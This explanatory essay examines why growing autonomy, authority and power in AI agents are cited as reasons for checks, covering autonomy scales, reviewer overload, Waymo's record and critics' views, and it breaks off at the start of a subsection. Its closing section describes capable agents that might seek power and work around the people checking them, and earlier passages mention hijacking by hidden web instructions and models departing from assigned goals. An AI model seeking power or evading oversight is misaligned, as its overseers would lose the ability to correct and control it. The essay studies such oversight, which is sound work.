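# Why growing autonomy and power in AI systems are taken as reasons for oversight and limits

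## Capability, autonomy, authority and power

Many researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, hold that a system which acts on its own needs closer supervision and firmer limits as it becomes more capable and can affect more of the world. They are mostly concerned with AI agents, which are AI systems that receive a goal, plan steps towards it and carry them out with some or no human approval along the way. For example, a shop might use a language model to handle complaints in one of two ways. In the first, the model reads the customer's message, works out what the shop owes and drafts a refund, which a clerk then sends or discards. In the second, the same model has a login to the payment system and issues the refund itself. The model is equally capable in both cases, but if it misreads an order for one lamp as an order for a hundred, the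 clerk can discard the draft in the first case, whereas in the second the shop has already paid the refund.

Distinguishing four things helps to say exactly how the two arrangements differ. *Capability* is what a system can do if it has the means and the chance. *Autonomy* is how much it does without a human deciding or approving each step. *Authority* is the permissions, accounts, tools and money that people have given it. *Power* is its ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Some researchers define power mathematically, as a system's average ability to achieve goals drawn at random.

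The shop can change one of these and leave the others roughly the same. If it gives the model the payment login but requires the clerk to approve every payment, the model gains authority but not autonomy. If it lets the model run unattended all night with a limit of £20 a customer, the model has high autonomy but little authority. Switching to a better model under the same rules raises only capability. Power barely changes in any of these cases, because refunds are one kind of outcome however many the model issues. A refund program with no limit could ruin the shop in an evening and still have little power in the sense just defined, which concerns how many different things a system can bring about rather than how much damage it can do.

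In practice, capability, autonomy, authority and power affect one another. People give more authority to a system that has done well, and a system skilled at breaking into computers may acquire a login that nobody gave it. The four are independent only in the sense that a system's level of one does not determine its level of the others. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, was not autonomous, but developers quickly adapted it to browse the web, design and run chemistry experiments, and operate other software, including other AI models. Most of these changes gave it tools and more freedom to act.

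A *check* is anything outside the system that can prevent, stop, reverse or penalise its actions. The clerk is a check, and so are the £20 limit and a bank that can claw a payment back. The model's own tendency to stop and ask when an order looks odd is welcome, but it is not a check under this definition, since it can be no more reliable than the model. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, do count such pauses as a kind of oversight in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). They found that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

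*Misalignment* is a system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues name two ways it can arise without malice. First, the reward signal, the score that steers a system's training, usually fails to capture everything the developers want, so the system pursues what they specified rather than what they meant. Second, training data never covers every relevant situation, so a system may pursue something undesirable in a new one. The case of the hundred lamps was an error rather than misalignment, because the model had the right aim and got a number wrong. When an agent steals because its owner told it to, people usually call that misuse. Error, misuse and misalignment have different causes and need different remedies, but the £20 limit contains the loss from any of them, which is one reason so much of the literature is about checks.

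Definitions of "agent" differ. Anthropic counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, use a stricter definition, under which the software must be able to make plans suited to its context, in an environment where the same action can have different results. A chatbot with a single search tool meets Anthropic's definition, but it is doubtful whether it meets the stricter one. Mitchell and colleagues add that philosophers commonly explain action by the beliefs and desires behind it, and that AI systems are not known to have either. The refund model can still have a goal in a weaker sense if it keeps choosing steps that lead to a refund, whether or not it wants anything.

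### Hard cases

A chess engine that beats every human player is enormously capable in one domain. It fits the definition of an agent and has full autonomy during a game, since nobody approves its moves. But it has authority only over the pieces, and so it has next to no power. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described checkers programs that learned from past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, were markedly better than the person who had programmed them. They were harmless as long as they played checkers. Wiener thought it quite likely, though, that someone would use learning machines to decide when to press the button in a nuclear war. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, and if the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, it might win on points in a war the country did not survive.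 It would use the same technique as the checkers programs, but people would have connected it to nuclear weapons.

The thermostat is at the other end. It switches the heating on and off for years without human approval. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) gives it as the usual example of a simple reflex agent, which follows fixed rules linking a condition to an action. A thermostat makes no plans, so it is not an AI agent in the sense used here. Still, it is about as autonomous as a system can be and nobody is afraid of it, which is good evidence that people do not fear autonomy alone.

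Trading programs are harder to place. Anthropic had Claude score nearly a million individual actions by agents built on its models for autonomy and for risk, each from 1 to 10. Trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, while moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. These scores are a model's estimates, each based on a single action, and Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. They do suggest that autonomy and risk do not always rise together in actual use. The harm a trading program can do depends largely on its authority, meaning the size of the account it controls, which the owner can increase without changing the code. A program that merely sells whenever a price drops by 5 per cent follows a fixed rule, as a thermostat does, but it has authority over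 money.

The definitions are hardest to apply to an adviser whose advice is always followed. Imagine a system that only writes recommendations to the head of a company, who has acted on every one of them for three years. It has no accounts or tools, and because a human decides each step, it strictly has no autonomy either. Yet its power is close to that of the head of the company. Wiener described a similar relationship in ancient slavery, where a clever Greek philosopher owned by a less intelligent Roman must often have dominated his master's actions instead of obeying his wishes. Bengio and colleagues expect competition to produce this situation again, as companies, governments and armies find human verification of AI decisions too expensive to keep up. They remark that AI systems need not plot for influence "if it is freely handed over".

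The head of the company can still refuse the adviser's advice, and three years of agreement prove little by themselves, since the head may have read everything carefully and found nothing to object to. The approval is a real check only if the head would have refused bad advice. Otherwise it is a formality, and it is more accurate to say that the adviser has low formal autonomy but high effective autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes a related point about two agents, one that can earn money unaided and another that needs a user's simple approval to do it. A safety test that looks only at unaided success would rate the second agent as safer, although the two pose similar risks.

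The last case is a coding agent with the credentials for a live database, the one customers are using at that moment. The agent may have the password only because a developer left it in a file. Its capability can be quite ordinary, and it doesn't have to be misaligned to cause a disaster, since one mistaken delete command is enough. It also has far more power than the refund program, because an agent that can write and run programs can do nearly anything that a program with those credentials can do, such as alter records, send messages in the company's name, or open accounts. Of the five cases, this one is closest to what companies actually deploy. Software engineering made up almost half of the actions in Anthropic's sample.

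### Three scales of autonomy

Three groups of researchers set out scales of autonomy in 2025, each based on a different question. Mitchell and colleagues, at the AI company Hugging Face, consider whether a program's flow is controlled by the human who wrote it or the model inside it. Feng and colleagues, at the University of Washington, consider what is left for the user to do. Adewumi and colleagues, at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden, adopt a scale that the engineer Bernard Zeigler proposed in 1990, which is based on where the system's objectives come from.

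| Step | Mitchell and colleagues: what the model controls | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | Adewumi and colleagues: what the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the program only displays its output | Operator | Achieves set objectives |
| 2 | Which path the program takes | Collaborator | Adapts to changes in its environment |
| 3 | Which tool to call, and with what inputs | Consultant | Develops its own objectives |
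| 4 | Whether to continue, and with which step | Approver | |
| 5 | Everything; it writes new code and runs it | Observer | |

The rows show only the order of the steps, so systems in the same row may differ in autonomy. Feng and colleagues explain their user roles with an imagined agent that has the same tools and receives the same request at every level, which is to help the user understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022. An operator does the planning, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on demand. A collaborator divides the work with the agent and can take over its share at any time. A consultant leaves the planning to the agent and advises it, when asked, on which literature to pursue. An approver hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle such as a login page or needs approval for a consequential action. An observer can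 only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

Because the model and the tools stay fixed, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from decisions about capability. Their example of a system with few tools and much autonomy is an agent that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day. On the scale of Mitchell and colleagues, that agent sits at the third or fourth step, depending on how its program runs. An agent that writes and runs new code, but must ask before every command, is at the top of Mitchell's scale and near the bottom of Feng's. The disagreement is only partly about wording. Mitchell and colleagues hold that people give up control with each step up the scale, but a rule that makes the agent ask first restores some of that control without moving the agent down a step.

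This problem is worst with the expression "fully autonomous". Mitchell and colleagues, who propose that nobody build such agents, use it for a system that creates and executes new code. Adewumi and colleagues use it for a system that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. Both uses have precedents. Adewumi and colleagues cite the Greek *autonomia*, giving oneself the law, and philosophers who hold that an autonomous being chooses its own aims. Feng and colleagues start from robotics, where the word means operating for a long time without a human operator. A robot can do that while serving someone else's aims throughout.

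Claude Code already counts as fully autonomous if the criterion is writing and running code. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. It may not qualify on a stricter reading, because Mitchell and colleagues also describe fully autonomous systems as running their own code "beyond predefined constraints", and a coding agent that must ask for permission does not obviously do that. Claude Code starts low on Feng's scale because the user must approve every action by default. Turning on automatic approval moves it up several steps, but not to the top, because the user can still interrupt and redirect it. On the scale from Zeigler, it is an agent that achieves set objectives and adapts as it goes. Whether any current system belongs on the highest step of that scale is open to dispute. Adewumi and colleagues cite experiments in which advanced models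 departed from the goal they had received, but doing so under test conditions falls well short of choosing one's aims in general.

### How the worry developed

The fear that machines might escape control is older than any of these scales. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing as expecting in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. Turing said little about how this would happen. In 1960, Wiener gave an explanation that does not require superhuman intellect. Machines act faster than people over a limited range of tasks, so people may understand what a machine is doing only after it has done it. An off-switch is of little use to someone who does not yet know to press it. Wiener compared this to a nervous disease in which the muscles are sound but send back no information about the position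 of the limbs, so the patient cannot stand. A computer that runs a bottle factory for maximum output may bankrupt the owner with unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that where nobody can interfere in time, people must make certain beforehand that the machine has the aim they truly want and not just "a colorful imitation of it".

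Wiener had thus already made both parts of the later argument, that a machine may have the wrong aim and that people may check it too late. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) added that machines could go on improving. A machine that far surpassed people in every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so could design still better ones. Good called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". As a writer for Gizmodo noticed, quotations often leave out this condition. They also often leave out that Good was in favour of building such a machine. The paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building one early.

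Steve Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) brought power, in the sense defined above, into the argument. Omohundro argued that advanced systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and gather resources, since both help with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), calling it instrumental convergence. He also argued that any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so a more intelligent system won't necessarily have better goals. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell attributed the problem to the practice of building machines to pursue a fixed objective. He proposed machines that remain uncertain about what people want and therefore have a reason to accept correction.

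Russell also co-wrote a paper with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern machine learning, and 22 others. It circulated in 2023 and was published in *Science* in May 2024. By then companies were openly trying to build general systems that act and pursue goals. Bengio and colleagues focus on the combination of capability and autonomy, writing that increases in both may soon "massively amplify AI's impact", for good and ill. They call it a consensus paper, but concede in the abstract that researchers do not agree on how exactly the extreme risks arise.

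### How much agents do alone

The best recent figures concern AI research itself, because the leading companies have begun to publish how much of it their agents do. OpenAI published its figures on 18 November 2026 in *Research acceleration* (2026). According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents worked without human intervention to complete an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks that researchers gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Some of the gain may come from a better choice of tasks, because researchers also changed what they delegated over those months. Results also varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports a success rate of 79 per cent for checking on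 training runs and a failure rate of 75 per cent for complex code that serves finished models.

An AI system can succeed at a task without working autonomously, since a person may have helped. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* (2026), from 6 September, reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months had involved at least one human intervention. People still set the research priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The same month, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, in which Claude graded each kind of research work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude led about 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a broad instruction while a human supervised.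 None of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reported.

Anthropic found that in real-world use in early 2026, the median stretch of uninterrupted work by Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. If capability alone had driven that growth, one would expect a jump with each new model, but the growth was smooth. User behaviour seems to explain part of it. New users let Claude Code act without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of their sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for beginners, so they were still monitoring its work.

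## The argument that risks grow with the benefits

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer steps by hand, presumably because approving them takes time. The argument for limits on AI agents starts from this ordinary fact. Mitchell and colleagues, Adewumi and colleagues and Bengio and colleagues all rely on some version of it, though none of them sets it out step by step. In full it has five premises:

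1. An agent is more useful the more it can do, the more it may touch and the less it waits for approval.
2. The same three things enlarge the harm that follows from an error, a hostile instruction or a wrong goal.
3. No present method shows in advance that an agent is free of these faults.
4. Without a check, the agent carries a fault through, and some of the results are irreversible.
5. Checks prevent more harm than the benefit they cost.

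The conclusion is that an agent's authority should not grow faster than the checks on it. This is weaker than the position of Mitchell and colleagues, who argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. The weaker conclusion still allows an agent to have wide authority if the checks are strong enough.

The first two premises are easiest to see when the same permission creates both the benefit and the risk. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an agent that can use its owner's bank account to buy things, and so could also drain the account. They reported in early 2025 that, for this reason, technology companies had held back agents that make purchases on their own. The access that makes the agent useful also makes the harm possible, whatever the cause. The agent may misread a price, or an outsider may hijack it with instructions hidden in a web page. It may also have a wrong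 goal, whether from a badly chosen reward or, as some researchers argue, from a tendency of capable systems to seek power.

Premise 2 is most secure for authority, because giving a system permission to delete records does not make mistaken deletions rarer. It is less secure for capability, because a better model usually makes fewer mistakes. The total harm from errors may therefore shrink even while the harm that a hijacker could do with the same agent grows. Autonomy is in between. If no person approves each step, the mistakes an approver would have caught go through, but the approver's own mistakes are avoided.

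Premise 3 rests partly on how developers make these systems. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote Judge, Nitzberg and Russell's observation that designers do not write a model's behaviour into its program, and that nobody can yet determine it by reading the code and parameters. Developers therefore depend on tests, which give evidence about the situations they include. A sceptic can fairly reply that nobody can prove a new employee free of faults either, but employers supervise new employees for that reason. A model's fault also spreads further than one employee's bad habit, because every copy of the model has it at once.

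Mitchell and colleagues support premise 4 with the history of nuclear false alarms. In 1980, computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the separate warning systems and found the error. The computers could raise an alarm but could not launch anything. One case doesn't show how often people catch such faults. Premise 4 also matters much less where someone can undo the result. For example, if an agent overwrites a document and the earlier version is one click away, the missing check wastes only a minute.

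### Same source, same proportion, greater size

People sometimes shorten the argument to saying that the risks of autonomy match its benefits. This can mean that the benefits and risks have the same source, as with the bank account. It can also mean that they grow in proportion, so that twice the work brings twice the harm, or that the risks outweigh the benefits, in which case people would be better off without the agent.

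Premises 1 and 2 establish only that the benefits and risks have a common source. A kitchen knife's edge makes it both useful and dangerous, and most households are glad to own one. Whether harm grows as fast as benefit has to be measured, and the answer can differ from one use to the next. The conclusion depends on premise 5, which compares the burden of a check with the harm it prevents, so an agent can be worth checking even if its benefits far outweigh its risks.

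### A reviewer who cannot keep up

Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. A reviewer reads every action and catches 80 per cent of the harmful ones. The owner then lets the agent take 20,000 actions a day without hiring another reviewer. The reviewer can still read only 2,000 a day, which is now a tenth of the total.

| | Original workload | Ten times the work, same reviewer |
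|---|---|---|
| Actions a year | 730,000 | 7,300,000 |
| Harmful actions | 73 | 730 |
| Caught by the reviewer | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Harmful actions that remain | 14.6 | 671.6 |
| Remaining harm per action | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in about 10,900 |

The work has increased 10-fold and the harm 46-fold, although neither the agent nor the reviewer has become worse. To keep harmful actions at 14.6 a year, the agent's error rate would have to fall from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 460,000.

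In general, if the work grows *k*-fold and the reviewer catches a share *q* of the harmful actions among those read, the harm grows by a factor of (*k* − *q*)/(1 − *q*). With no reviewer, *q* is zero and the harm grows exactly as fast as the work. Any growth beyond that comes from the reviewer reading a shrinking share of the work. The multiple is therefore larger for a better reviewer. One who catches 95 per cent leaves 3.65 harmful actions a year at first, but about 661 after the expansion, a 181-fold rise. An organisation that owes its good record to excellent review therefore faces the largest proportional rise in harm if its work outgrows that review.

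The owner may still have been right to expand. If each action earns £1 and each harmful action costs £5,000, the owner makes £657,000 a year under the original workload and £3,942,000 after the expansion. That is six times as much, even though the harm has grown far faster than the work. If each harmful action costs £20,000 instead, the expansion turns a yearly gain of £438,000 into a loss of more than £6 million. The break-even point is £10,000, where an extra unreviewed action costs on average as much as it earns. So harm can grow much faster than the benefit and still be smaller, and premise 5 is false for some checks, such as having a clerk approve every 5p refund, which costs the shop more than it saves.

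The example also assumes that the reviewer picks actions at random. If all the harmful actions were of a few recognisable kinds that made up a tenth of all actions, the reviewer could read only those kinds and leave 146 harmful actions, so the harm would rise no faster than the work. An AI reviewer that read everything and caught 80 per cent of the harmful actions would also leave 146. But it may overlook what the agent overlooked, especially if the two had similar training. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence for this reason. If shared blind spots cut the AI reviewer's catch rate to 40 per cent, 438 harmful actions would remain, 30 times the original number.

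Something similar to the worked example happened at a mid-sized software company, where the chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) grew 3.1-fold from its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent. Together, these figures imply that about nine times as many changes went through without human review. The remaining human review was also less thorough, since the share of changes on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent.

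By the logic of the worked example, faults should have multiplied, but the share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and AI-written changes were no more likely to precede a bug fix than a new feature. Automated reviewers may have caught the faults, since their coverage rose from about 19 to 84 per cent, or the AI may have made fewer errors than the example assumes. The faults may also have gone unnoticed, because reversals do not capture service failures or code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. He and colleagues claim only to have evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Their findings still make it difficult to apply the arithmetic mechanically, because it assumes that only human attention catches errors.

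Other evidence shows the same strain on reviewers, but not the resulting harm. Bodkin and colleagues found that code output in leading open-source AI projects had increased while people wrote fewer review comments per line, and far fewer for accounts that run automated agents. They argue that the volume of code could overwhelm human oversight long before AI writes anything that an expert cannot understand. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found no support for the idea that AI reviewers remove this strain. That finding is a correlation, and the interviews suggest that teams may turn to AI review because they already have too much to read.

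### When one error costs more than all the rest

Suppose that harmful actions no longer all cost the same. Out of every 1,000, 999 cost £100 each and one costs £10 million because it destroys a company's database along with the backups. The average cost is then about £10,100, and 99 per cent of it comes from the single disaster. The company can expect such a disaster once in 68 years with the original workload, and about once every 18 months after the tenfold expansion.

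An owner who ran the agent for ten years at the original workload would have an 86 per cent chance of seeing no disaster. In that case, the average cost of an error in accurate records would be £100, about a hundredth of the true figure. If a disaster also closes the company, even the true average understates the harm, because there are no later years in which to earn the money back. At the expanded workload, the chance of getting through ten years without a disaster is about 1 in 800.

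The difficulty of testing for rare disasters is the strongest support for premise 3. In the example, a disaster follows 1 action in 10 million. By a standard rule in statistics, a tester would need about 30 million actions without a disaster, or 41 years of the original workload, to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than this. Simulations run faster, but they help only to the extent that they resemble real conditions. Hostile instructions also have no fixed disaster rate that testing could estimate, because attackers will look for whatever the tests left out.

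Rare disasters also change which checks are worth having. If the owner keeps a backup that the agent cannot reach, and this limits the largest possible loss to £10,000, the average cost of a harmful action falls from £10,100 to about £110. The agent can then do ten times the work under the same overstretched reviewer with expected losses of about £74,000 a year. That is about half the £147,000 expected without the backup when the reviewer read everything. The conclusion would therefore be bad advice for this owner if "checks" meant only human approval.

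### Fourteen values

Mitchell and colleagues make the most direct attempt to show that "risks to people increase with the autonomy of a system". They collected statements about AI agents from research literature, product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. From these they drew up a list of 14 values that people hope agents will serve or fear they will damage. For each value, they judged what happens as an agent moves up their five-step scale of autonomy.

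They marked only risk for nine of the values: accuracy, consistency, flexibility, humanlikeness, privacy, safety, security, trust and truthfulness. In each case, the agent inherits the risk from the language model inside it, greater autonomy amplifies the risk, or both. They marked both benefit and risk for the other five: assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability. For example, an agent that needs less guidance can give more help to a blind user on a busy staircase, but it can also put more people out of work.

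Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on a structured reading of what people have written about agents. They provide no measurements, such as accident rates or a comparison of the same agent at two levels of autonomy. Some of their reasoning does explain how autonomy could add risk. On security, they note that developers control the code available to an agent at the first four levels of autonomy and can block its communication with outsiders, whereas an agent that writes its own code may open a route that no developer foresaw. On privacy, they say little more than that giving up control creates more potential for breaches, which nearly restates their conclusion.

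The split of nine and five also depends on some debatable marks. Under safety, Mitchell and colleagues list robots that defuse bombs or work in hazardous factories, but they mark the value as risk alone. Under accuracy, they write that greater autonomy makes an accurate system more useful, and under flexibility, that it saves the user time. If these three values moved to the mixed group, six would show only risk and eight would show both risk and benefit. Counting values is also a poor guide because one value may matter more than the other thirteen. Mitchell and colleagues themselves single out safety because lives depend on it.

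"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" concludes that there is "no clear benefit of fully autonomous AI agents". This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own entries, according to which assistance increases with each level of autonomy and an accurate system could make people more efficient as its autonomy rises. It is even harder to reconcile with the popularity of Claude Code, which is fully autonomous in the sense that it writes and runs new code.

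The claim is more plausible if full autonomy means freedom to act beyond any limits that people have set. A user gains a lot from an agent that seldom needs interrupting, but it is hard to name anything more the user would gain from one that nobody could interrupt. Even for a spacecraft that must act without asking because it is out of radio contact, engineers can decide before launch what it may do. Read this way, the claim is probably right, but it rules out few of the agents that companies sell. Some of the opponents whom Mitchell and colleagues cite hope that strong AI will counterbalance human error and irrationality, and people can now compare AI drivers with human drivers on the roads.

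### The driverless car as a counterexample

Waymo, the American company that runs driverless taxis, publishes its crash record next to an estimate for human drivers in the same areas. By June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They were in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for the human benchmark, which is a reduction of 82 per cent, or 841 crashes over that distance. The reduction was 95 per cent for crashes that caused serious injury or death. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault and adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

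So more autonomy does not always mean more harm. Human drivers speed, drink and look at their phones, and a car without a human driver avoids these faults. Premise 2 still holds, but only because it concerns the harm a fault causes once it occurs. Total harm also depends on how often faults occur, and autonomy can make them much rarer.

Empty miles are only a minor problem for Waymo's safety figures. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger, which leaves nobody inside the car to hurt. But Waymo counts injuries to anyone involved in a crash. Crashes in which an airbag went off, a measure that does not depend on passengers, were also 82 per cent below the human rate. Even if every passenger mile required an extra empty mile, two miles at 18 per cent of the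 human crash rate would still be far safer than one mile at the full rate.

The more serious reply is that Waymo earned this record in a limited domain. The comparison covers surface streets, not freeways, in five urban areas with little or no snow. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles, even at 271 million, to show a statistically significant difference in deaths, the rarest and worst outcome. This is a real case of the testing problem in the worked example. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who calls the cars highly automated rather than autonomous because remote staff help them out of difficulties. Reimer adds that the software keeps changing, so the older miles may not reflect how the cars drive now. Waymo answers that its remote staff supply information when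 a car requests it, and that an outside audit found this arrangement consistent with calling the cars autonomous.

Waymo's good record followed long testing, which California requires by law. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that the maker of a light vehicle must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and then 50,000 without one before it can apply to offer a service. The California State Assembly counted 36 companies with permits to test with a driver but only six with permits to test without one. Cruise, once a rival of Waymo, had lost its permits for driverless testing and deployment. Waymo's record is therefore evidence about autonomy under strong checks, and it cannot show how driverless cars would have done if any company had been free to release them.

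Waymo's freeway service then showed that a good record does not always carry over to new conditions. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. It restricted them in May 2026 after incidents in construction zones, made corrections and brought them back gradually from late July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and in a separate incident a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Six days later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), the department called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the earlier corrections had not prevented a recurrence.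 Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips in the rest of the country. According to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026), it had allowed them in five of its 13 operating areas.

Nobody was hurt, and the ban does not change Waymo's record on surface streets. But it is evidence against assuming that a system with an excellent record in one setting is ready for the next. Waymo evaluates every new version of its software before release, yet its cars repeated a fault that the company knew about and had tried to correct. Three cars entered the same closure, which also suggests that cars running the same software are more likely to make the same mistake on the same day than three human drivers would be.

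California's response is a fair example of what the conclusion recommends. The department barred Waymo's cars from freeways but let the service continue on other roads. Hubbard reports that the service gave roughly 357,000 rides a week in the state in September. To return to the freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond safely. The state had already prepared for smaller restrictions of this sort. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes a rule under which driverless vehicles must leave an area and stay out of it during a public safety incident. It is unclear whether the freeway ban has made anyone safer. People also drive into roadworks, and Waymo has too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison, so passengers who now take a human-driven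 car on the freeway may be at greater risk than before.

### Resilience and the price of waiting

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, dispute the claim that AI systems gain power as they become more capable. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change how people work. Researchers may improve a model in months, but hospitals, companies and governments decide what it is allowed to do, and they move slowly, especially where mistakes can kill. They expect that a system will have to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with major ones, so one that followed instructions too literally would fail at some small task long before it had the power to do enormous damage.

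They favour checks such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-outs and giving each system only the permissions it needs. Their wider policy is resilience, which means preparing society to absorb and recover from harm of any kind. They prefer this to keeping powerful models in a few hands, which they think governments could hardly enforce and would leave everyone dependent on a few points of failure. Anything that can reverse an agent's actions is a check, so a good part of resilience also consists of checks. They therefore disagree with the five-premise argument mostly about which checks to build and how urgently.

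Driverless cars fit their account well, since permission came in stages over years, but software does not. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote almost none of the pull requests before the June 2025 mandate and about 90 per cent by April 2026. Automated review overtook human review within months of the mandate, and late in the period the company began to let AI approve some changes by itself. The company may have moved so fast because mistakes in customer-service software rarely kill anyone. But an agent that writes and runs code can affect a great deal beyond the program it is working on, so it is worrying that adoption in software has not been as slow as expected.

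Resilience also can't undo every loss. The backup in the worked example works because a company can restore a database, but no one can restore a person's life or make a leaked secret confidential again. Protection against losses of this kind has to come mostly from prevention. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that most harms are recoverable and that a society which prepares only for the worst case will neglect the more common harms. The weight each side deserves depends on how likely irreversible harms are, and there is very little evidence about that because such events are rare.

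The remaining objection is that checks also lead to deaths and lost income. Waymo cites a modelling study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which releasing driverless cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. If the software company had insisted on as much human review per change as before, with the same load on each reviewer, its output could have grown only 1.5-fold instead of 3.1-fold. It would have given up about half of its output, and the crude measures available showed no harm for the extra review to prevent.

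Because of these drawbacks, premise 5 cannot hold for every check. But the case for releasing cars early depends on knowing that they are at least slightly safer than people. Waymo knows this because police forces have counted human crashes for decades and its cars went through the staged tests. An agent that answers a company's email, moves its money and rewrites its software has no comparable benchmark. Without one, nobody can tell whether a delayed agent is safer or more dangerous than a human worker, and some of the money spent on checks goes towards finding out.

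A company that deploys an AI agent may also not bear all of the risk. Catalini and colleagues model an economy in which the cost of automating a task falls quickly while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time. More and more tasks then become cheap to hand to an agent but too expensive to check. In the model, companies find it profitable to deploy unverified agents for these tasks because they keep the gains while other people bear part of the risk. This is theory, not observation, and the gap would be smaller if verification also became cheap. But the point about incentives doesn't depend on the details of the model. A shop that pays for its own mistaken refunds is in a much better position to judge whether a check is worth having than a company whose mistakes also harm others. When such a company drops a check because it slows the work down, it has weighed the cost of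 the check against only its own losses, so its decision is poor evidence that the check was not worth having.

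## Whether capable systems would seek power

Some researchers think that much more capable agents would try to gain and keep power, because power helps with almost any goal, and would therefore work against the people checking them. This would differ from the failures of simpler systems, such as a refund agent that misreads a price but doesn't try to hide the mistake, or a driverless car that enters a closed road but doesn't resist the engineers who correct it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, draws a contrast with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. Checks on a power-seeking agent would have to work even while the agent looked for ways around them.

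### Different goals, similar means

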